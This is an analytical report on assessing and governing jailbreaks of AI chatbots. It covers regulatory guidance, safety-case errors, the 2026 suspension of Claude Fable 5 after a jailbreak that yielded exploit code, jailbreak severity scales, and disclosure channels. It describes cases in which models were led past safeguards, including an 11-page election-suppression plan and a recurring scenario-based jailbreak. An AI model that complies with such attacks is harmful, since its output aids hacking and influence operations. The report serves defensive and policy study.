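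NIST's advice on red teams resembles the rules in the safety case but adds a useful one. If testers use a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, the stand-in should be at least as easy as the real task, so that failing at it is evidence that they would also fail at the real one. NIST also suggests a "margin of safety", a gap between the estimated risk and the level the developer will accept, to allow for what attackers learn after release. This differs from a classifier's safety margin. In the worked example, NIST's margin is the gap between 0.08 and 0.1, which is far too small.

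NIST's guidance is voluntary and still a draft. NIST published the second version in January 2025 and closed comments that March, but Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no final version.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more legal weight. It is also voluntary, but companies can follow it to meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may show compliance in other ways, and the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models on 2 August 2026. Companies that sign the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which covers the most advanced models, commit to a written framework for keeping systemic risks "acceptable". They also recognise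 the importance of checking continuously whether their mitigations work.

The chapter applies to models, not to the systems built from them. This is an awkward fit for public chatbots, because much of a safety case depends on classifiers, account checks and monitoring, which belong to the system. The chapter does tell signatories to take context into account when they assess a model.

None of AISI, NIST or the Code sets a number for acceptable risk. NIST refers to each organisation's own risk tolerance. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a sample framework based mainly on the chapter (METR, 2025), and the framework has a section for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The developer in the worked example could have chosen a threshold of 0.3 and passed even with the month-long leak. An outsider can check the arithmetic but has no official standard for judging the threshold.

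### Where the number of users enters EU law

The AI Act's rules for the most advanced models depend mainly on how much computation was used in training, although the Commission may also consider the number of registered users. User numbers matter more directly under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU.

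The European Commission named ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, dated 31 August 2026. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that it is the first AI chatbot to receive the label, and that OpenAI had declared about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function. By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security, along with the spread of illegal content. An outside auditor will check its compliance every year, and fines can reach 6% of global annual revenue.

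The DSA's list names both minors and mental well-being, whereas NIST's guidance on misuse excludes accidental harm, such as harm to a distressed teenager from a chatbot that agrees too readily. But the designation rests on ChatGPT's ability to search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe the duties as applying to the search function, whose 159.1 million users they call only a slice of ChatGPT's total. They expect the Commission's supervision over the coming months to answer many of the open questions. One of these is presumably how the duties apply to a conversation that runs for weeks without a search, as some of the most harmful conversations might.

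The DSA's threshold of 45 million EU users triggers extra duties but doesn't limit how often a service may fail. A chatbot with 44 million EU users that failed four times as often per user as ChatGPT's search would produce more failures in total, yet escape those duties. The DSA applies alongside the AI Act, and Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* warns that the two sets of duties don't correspond neatly. A developer could end up writing one risk assessment for its model and another for its service, with different assumptions about the same users.

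### Errors that make the argument fail

Sometimes a developer tests a different system from the one it releases. A sign of this is that the report names the model but not the version of the classifiers, the access route or the tools attached. Much of the outside testing of Claude Fable 5 had this weakness, though Anthropic disclosed it. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from GovAI, recommends judging the safeguards separately for each major way of offering a model, since a company may protect its website and its API differently. NIST suggests that a developer consider red-teaming again if it adds safeguards after the first round.

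Small differences between testing and deployment can matter too. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer patches jailbreaks every 24 hours once the chatbot is released, but during the test it also patches after every three requests that a red-teamer gets answered. They justify this by assuming that a novice can't use more than three answers a day. That may be true of slow laboratory work, but someone debugging attack code could use 50 in an evening, in which case the test would make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

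A second mistake is to assume that attackers stop at the first refusal. Developers make it when their main evidence is the share of single harmful requests that the model refuses. Suppose a model refuses 98% of these requests and its developer concludes that 20 of the 1,000 attackers will get help. If each attacker makes ten independent tries, about 183 of them succeed, and the extra attacks rise from 0.08 to 0.73 a year. The 2% in the worked example is the share of attackers who succeed after all their attempts, and a developer can estimate it only by letting red-teamers keep trying.

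A single threshold for all harms is too strict for some and too loose for others. A limit of 0.1 extra successes a year would be impossible to meet for romance scams on a service with a billion users, yet it would allow an average of one artificial pandemic every ten years. Developers often make this mistake by using a single pass rate for a mixed set of tests. A model that blocks 95% of 1,000 harmful requests could still answer half of the 100 that concern biology, if all 50 failures are in that group. Separate thresholds can also mislead. Ten kinds of harm at 0.09 extra successes a year would each meet the 0.1 limit but add up to 0.9, so the developer also needs a limit on the total for harms of similar severity.

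The last error is to give no date for review. A safety case can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. If the number of users doubles and the share with harmful intent stays the same, the 1,000 people in the worked example become 2,000, and the extra successes rise from 0.08 to 0.16, past the threshold. Clymer and colleagues want red-teaming to continue for as long as the chatbot is available, partly because many more people look for jailbreaks after release. A developer that can't do this could at least set an expiry date and list the events that would bring it forward, such as a new tool, a large rise in users or the release of a strong open-weight model.

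## Rating a jailbreak found after release and responding to it

A safety case relies on the developer to notice new jailbreaks, judge their severity correctly and fix the serious ones in time. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government judged the same jailbreak very differently, with no shared standard for settling the disagreement, and Claude Fable 5 went offline for nearly three weeks.

### The Fable 5 suspension

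Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to prompt it to identify several software flaws despite its classifiers. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. US officials learned of Amazon's report, and at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June Anthropic received an export control directive. The directive barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. In response, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, the US had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model.

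On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier trained to block the Amazon technique.

The government published little about its reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. CNAS reports that officials said a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak, and that the directive came after Anthropic did not immediately fix it and disable access. The accounts also differ on how many people had jailbroken the model. CNAS mentions researchers at Amazon and several other companies, while Anthropic understood that the government had heard about one technique.

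The government's worry makes more sense given what the underlying model can do. Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves* describes a talk that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave to about 700 security specialists in March. He showed how he had used the company's AI to find and exploit flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs billions of devices, and two days later he told colleagues that he didn't think they should release Mythos yet. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. An official who knew this might have cared less about what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable than about their getting past its safeguards, because the next person might get more. The fear is reasonable, but one narrow bypass is weak evidence for it, since nearly every model has narrow bypasses.

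Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. On the day of the directive, it said that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws, and that the flaws the model found were minor and already known. Anthropic later reported that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. It also argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything, because nobody knows how to make a model that resists every jailbreak.

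The comparison with other models is strong evidence if Anthropic did it well, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and already knew which flaws to look for. Its first statement also didn't mention the demonstration code. Writing attack code is in a category that Fable 5's classifiers should block, according to the list Anthropic published in July. The exception for things other models can already do covers finding flaws but not writing attack code. The classifiers therefore seem to have missed code they should have blocked, even if it was of little use to an attacker.

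Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first programme to pay people for reporting software flaws, thought the jailbreak was hardly a jailbreak. In remarks Willison quoted, she pointed out that defenders need a model that can fix a flaw, explain why the fix matters and write a test to confirm it works. Such a test often tries the attack and checks that it fails, so it can look much like the code that worried the government. She concluded that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

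Other outsiders gave the government's position more support or withheld judgement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that limited jailbreaks in high-risk areas are still dangerous, though they call the one in Fable "alleged". CNAS considered the severity of the Fable jailbreak unresolved. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls in the George W. Bush administration, welcomed the end of the restrictions but wrote on LinkedIn that the episode illustrated the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop.

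The suspension probably prevented few attacks. Anyone could have found the same flaws with another company's model, and the directive as written would have left an American criminal with full access. The suspension gave Anthropic time to train the new classifier, and it gave CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, time to examine the safeguards. But Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reports their view accurately, the case for taking the model offline is weaker.

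The two sides may have been arguing about more than severity. Hindustan Times reports that some officials wanted Anthropic to acknowledge that it could have handled the release and its communication with the White House better. The company had already clashed with the Pentagon that year over military use of its models. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes commerce secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

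### Anthropic's draft severity scale

In July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it had worked on with partners including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose researchers had found the disputed jailbreak. Scores on four axes determine whether a finding rates CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical).

| Axis | What it measures | Bottom of the axis | Top of the axis |
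| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have | 0 if it adds nothing, and scoring stops | 4 for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many different targets, tasks or kinds of attack it works on | 0 if it works on a single software flaw | Works on many |
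| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with chatbots it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works with one prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Full score if it is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

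Capability gain, the first axis, concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization, the third, concerns skill with chatbots. A jailbreak might need a very experienced prompter and still produce something that would impress a professional hacker. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who has to pick the one real flaw out of 20 supposed ones must supply much of the expertise themselves.

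The grader adds up the four scores, and the total determines the level. Anthropic wants each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding suits this aim if each extra point stands for a multiplication of the danger, because adding points then multiplies the dangers together, just as adding logarithms multiplies numbers. The exception is a jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can do, because multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. The draft therefore rates a jailbreak CJS-0 if it scores zero for capability gain, however easy or well publicized it is.

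The total sets a minimum level, which graders may raise but not lower. Reasons to raise it include a jailbreak that the developer can't fix soon, several open findings that are worse together, and a single output so dangerous that it needs its own response. The last reason makes up for a weakness of the breadth axis, which gives zero to a technique that exposes only one flaw, however bad.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 that affected a widely used logging component. In two of its examples, someone jailbreaks a hypothetical model that month and has it find the flaw. Both examples assume that no other tool could find Log4Shell then, so the jailbreak is severe. In the third, someone gets a model to find Log4Shell today, when every security scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak rates CJS-0.

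By the same reasoning, Amazon's finding would presumably rate CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. Anthropic drafted the scale within weeks of a dispute in which this rule would have favoured the company, though that doesn't make the scale wrong.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, released a framework for grading jailbreaks that is meant to work across companies. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* compares it to CVSS, the scoring system security teams use for ordinary software flaws. Version 1.0 is still a proposal. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

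Graders give four scores from 0 to 3. Two of them measure severity:

- Capability gain is 0 if the jailbreak offers nothing better than existing models or tools. It is 3 if the jailbroken model can attack about as well as it could with no safeguards at all.
- Capability scope is 0 if the jailbreak works only for one specific action or target. It is 3 if the jailbreak works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated areas of hacking, such as finding flaws and writing malware.

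The other two measure likelihood:

- Ease of deployment is 0 if an expert has to steer the model throughout, and 3 if a novice can set off an automated attack with little effort.
- Ease of discovery is 0 if finding the jailbreak takes a great deal of money, special access or special equipment, and 3 if anyone can look it up.

The framework combines severity and likelihood into a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most, because it acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that helps someone knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Criminals already sell this as a service, so the help is worth little to an attacker unless it produces a better attack than they could buy. The developer should still respond to a jailbreak that scores zero, but through ordinary measures such as enforcing the usage policy.

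The two scales look much alike, and Tom's Hardware suspects that Anthropic influenced the Forum's version, though it has no confirmation.

### One jailbreak on both scales

Suppose a researcher finds one prompt wording that gets a chatbot to write both password-stealing malware and programs for breaking into several makes of outdated office router. It works on the first try, and the researcher found it in one evening with an ordinary account. Free hacking tools already do most of this, so the jailbreak mainly saves a beginner some time. The researcher reports it privately, and a week later a stranger finds it too and posts it on a forum.

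| Axis | Anthropic's scale | Forum's framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Low, but above 0 | 1 |
| Breadth or scope | High | 3 |
| Ease of use | High | 3 |
| Discovery, while the report is private | 0, because a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | 2, because finding it cost little |
| Discovery, once it is public | Full score | 3 |

The Forum's scores are rough judgements. They change little when the jailbreak becomes public, because the Forum asks how hard a technique is to find, whereas Anthropic also asks who knows it now. Anthropic's version is better for deciding what to do today, but its rating depends on how secret the jailbreak is, which could change overnight. It is also ambiguous here, because a jailbreak that someone found in an evening might count as "so easy to find that it might as well be public", which earns the full score. Two careful graders could therefore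 give it scores at opposite ends of the axis.

The bigger difference is in the final rating. Under Anthropic's rules, the high scores on the other axes raise the total, and nobody may lower the level afterwards. Under the Forum's rules, the cap for a capability gain of 1 keeps the rating down. Relative to other findings, the public version of this jailbreak would therefore probably look more serious on Anthropic's scale than on the Forum's.

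There is a good case for Anthropic's approach on a service with very many users. To use invented figures, a jailbreak that raises 10,000 beginners' chances of a successful break-in by one percentage point each causes 100 extra break-ins, while one that raises ten experts' chances by 50 points each causes five. The experts' break-ins could still do more damage, since experts tend to pick more valuable targets. But neither scale has an axis for the number of people who will use a jailbreak, so a technique would get the same score on a chatbot with 10,000 users as on one with a billion.

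If the free tools were as good as the jailbroken chatbot, both scales would give zero for capability gain, and the developer would handle the finding as routine.

### Problems with the scales

Both scales depend on a baseline, and the argument over Fable 5 was mostly about that baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question that might need shared industry practices. Anthropic's baseline includes scanners, public attack tools and similar openly available resources. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum's also includes what the black market sells. A novice with no criminal contacts can't buy from the black market, so the Forum's baseline would be too high for that person and the score too low.

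As with marginal risk, a grader should record the baseline and its date. For a jailbreak, the grader should also record whether the other models were told where to look. In the Fable case, an outside body could have run the same comparison on Amazon's examples and published the result. CNAS proposes a similar process, in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from several companies.

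The choice of grader matters as much as the grading criteria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers have a reason to underrate findings, because they like to announce that their models have withstood outside attacks. Governments may have reasons to overrate findings, particularly when they are already in a dispute with the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent expert to hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to publish how often it did so.

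CNAS suggests a different set of questions for officials, about a jailbreak's universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. All but depth roughly match the company scales. Depth is whether a jailbreak survives only one exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task the model carries out by itself. Adding depth to the company scales would be useful, since UK testers got Fable 5 to answer single harmful questions within hours but needed days to extend the jailbreak to multi-step hacking.

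Both scales cover only hacking, so neither can rate a jailbreak used to plan election manipulation. In October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described how *Transformer*, a publication about AI, had jailbroken Claude Opus 4.6 through a long conversation. The model wrote an 11-page plan to discourage Americans from voting, which included 135 fake TikTok personas, another 3,000 accounts to flood comment sections, and Detroit, Atlanta and Las Vegas as targets. Even with a broader scale, it isn't clear what capability gain would mean here, because any political consultant could write such a plan and, as described earlier, influence operations with far more resources have mostly reached few people.

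Applying the hacking scales to biology would misrate some jailbreaks. Anthropic's scale gives the most points for helping experts, since expert hackers can do the most damage with a better tool. In biology, much of the worry is about novices, who outnumber experts and can't do much without help. A jailbreak that took a beginner through the basics might score low on a hacking scale and still be very serious.

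The last problem is that jailbreaks that seem minor on their own can be serious in combination. Suppose an attack needs six steps, and six people each find a jailbreak that unlocks one of them. Each jailbreak would get zero for breadth if it worked on only one flaw, and perhaps a low score for capability gain, because one step alone isn't much use. But someone who collected all six could carry out the whole attack. Anthropic lets graders raise the level when open findings are worse together. This helps if the developer knows about all six, but not if three are on a private channel or work only on another company's chatbot.

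Low-rated findings can also add up. Anthropic says each level is "several times" as serious as the one below. If the factor were four, to pick a number for illustration, one critical finding would be as serious as 64 low ones. A developer that always works on the critical findings and leaves a few hundred low ones in the queue may be leaving most of the danger in place.

### Deciding what to do about a finding

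A rating is useful only if it changes what the developer does next. The first step is triage, in which the developer reproduces the jailbreak and finds out how much it lets users do. The developer also tries reworded versions, because a jailbreak that looks narrow in the report may be one case of a broader technique. Trying the jailbreak on other models measures the baseline and identifies other companies that need a warning.

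The response should match the rating. CNAS lists four options for the model itself, from mildest to most severe: patching the one jailbreak, rebuilding the safeguards, limiting access to people with verified identities, and closing public access. Governments can also protect the likely victims. If a jailbreak makes it easier to attack a certain kind of equipment, warning the equipment's owners may do more good than anything the chatbot company does, particularly if other models can give the same help.

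For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is using to cause devastation in power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch its reporting channels around the clock. The promise sets no time limit for confirmation, and the Fable case shows that people can argue about severity for weeks. A developer doesn't need to be sure of the severity before taking reversible steps, such as lowering the classifier's threshold on the affected subject or sending those requests to a weaker model for a few days.

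A lasting fix usually means retraining a classifier, as Anthropic did in June. Eighteen days passed between the directive and the end of the controls, though that time included negotiations as well as engineering. The new classifier's success rate of over 99% applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. A better test would also include variations that the developer kept out of the training data, because an attacker will try variations as soon as the original stops working.

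The developer also has to check how many harmless requests the fix will block, which takes a large test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fix raises the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.06%. In a test of 10,000 harmless requests, it would block about six instead of five, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In a test of a million, it would block about 600 instead of 500, a difference that chance would rarely produce. On the example service from earlier, with its 25 billion messages a week, it would block 2.5 million more messages every week. Anthropic didn't publish how much its new classifier raised the false-positive rate, so outsiders can't tell how many more harmless requests it blocks.

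Once the developer understands the jailbreak, it should warn whoever else is exposed. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for independent testing. The Frontier Model Forum has an agreement that lets its member companies exchange such information, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the companies to publish how much they use it. A warning is most urgent when the same technique works on several chatbots, because a fix by one company only moves attackers to the others.

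As the last step, after the fix, the developer can publish a notice describing the type of technique, the rating and its baseline, how long the fix took and how it affected false positives, while leaving out the prompt. Software companies routinely publish such notices. Without them, nobody outside the company can learn whether fixes usually take two days or two months, and fix time was among the more important inputs in the worked safety case.

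### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

All of this assumes that the person who finds a jailbreak tells the developer. Someone who finds a way to get help with biological or chemical weapons can apply to the OpenAI and Anthropic bounty programmes, but must accept the confidentiality agreements mentioned earlier. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to discuss jailbreaks without its express consent, even after it has fixed them, and OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the terms don't clearly allow a participant to warn a second company about a jailbreak that also works on its model. This restriction is the hardest to defend, because it can leave the second company's users exposed and protects only the first company's reputation.

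A limited period of silence is easier to justify, because posting a working jailbreak for weapons before the developer has fixed it also gives it to people who would use it. The traditional compromise in security is an embargo of a few months. During the embargo, the finder may privately tell the other affected companies, and afterwards the finder may publish. Moussouris, quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, asks why anyone would sign a confidentiality agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it.

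Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, and points people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and found that a user could rate a reply as unsafe but couldn't describe the method that produced it. They also dispute Google's reason because some techniques let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

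In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI at the email address the company gives for this purpose. He included redacted evidence that its chatbot had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence, because a written record of a known danger could later help someone suing the company. They can't show that this was xAI's reason, and the company may not have read the report.

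Anthropic's treatment of hacking jailbreaks is more open. After the Fable 5 dispute, it started a programme on HackerOne, a website that handles reports of security flaws for many companies. Anyone can submit a Fable 5 jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, report it to other companies, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. However, the programme doesn't pay, and the one that does requires confidentiality and covers a different subject. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast to outside pressure rather than a difference in danger. This seems right, since the dangers of biological weapons would justify a reporting channel at least as good.

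They propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would do four things:

- accept reports all year round
- grade them by one public standard, with specialists checking the dangerous answers
- tell every affected company and government at once, under a limited embargo
- pay the finders and publish how often jailbreaks occur and how quickly each company fixes them

Some of this would be hard to set up. The clearinghouse's large collection of working jailbreaks would make it an attractive target for spies and criminals. It would also depend on companies paying for an organisation that publishes their failures. Gleave's non-profit tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in how the industry organises such work, but he also has more experience of the current arrangements than most critics.

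A similar institution, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, already exists for ordinary software. Since 1988 it has taken reports of flaws, passed them to the affected companies and published notices after the fix. It has also handled jailbreaks. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes one called Inception, which relies on an imagined scenario and worked on eight services, including Claude. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own but thought their systemic nature raised the risk. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, though companies can still decline to take part.

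Reporting a jailbreak also does limited good if the fix doesn't last. *Anthropic* (2026), a December item on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr that draws on IEEE Spectrum, relays a security researcher's complaint. In July he and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's CERT had described seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. After he reported those two, Anthropic marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market launch, he tried one again with the same prompts, and it still worked. He says Anthropic didn't answer his reports.

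This is one man's account, and the answers he obtained, such as recipes for petrol bombs and methamphetamine, may add little to what a search engine offers. A hacking scale wouldn't cover them. The complaint is still serious, because the same prompts should be the easiest thing for a developer to block. The jailbreak he tried has the same name, Inception, as the one in CERT/CC's notice, which recorded in April 2025 that affected companies had changed their services to prevent it. If they are the same jailbreak, Claude was still vulnerable, or vulnerable again, more than a year and a half later.

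A jailbreak can return even if the developer handled the original report carefully. A fix trained into one model may not carry over to its successor, and narrowing a classifier to reduce false positives may let an old jailbreak work again. Software engineers guard against this with regression tests, which check each new version for every past fault. A chatbot developer could keep every reported jailbreak, along with reworded versions, run them all before each release and after each classifier change, and publish how many still work.
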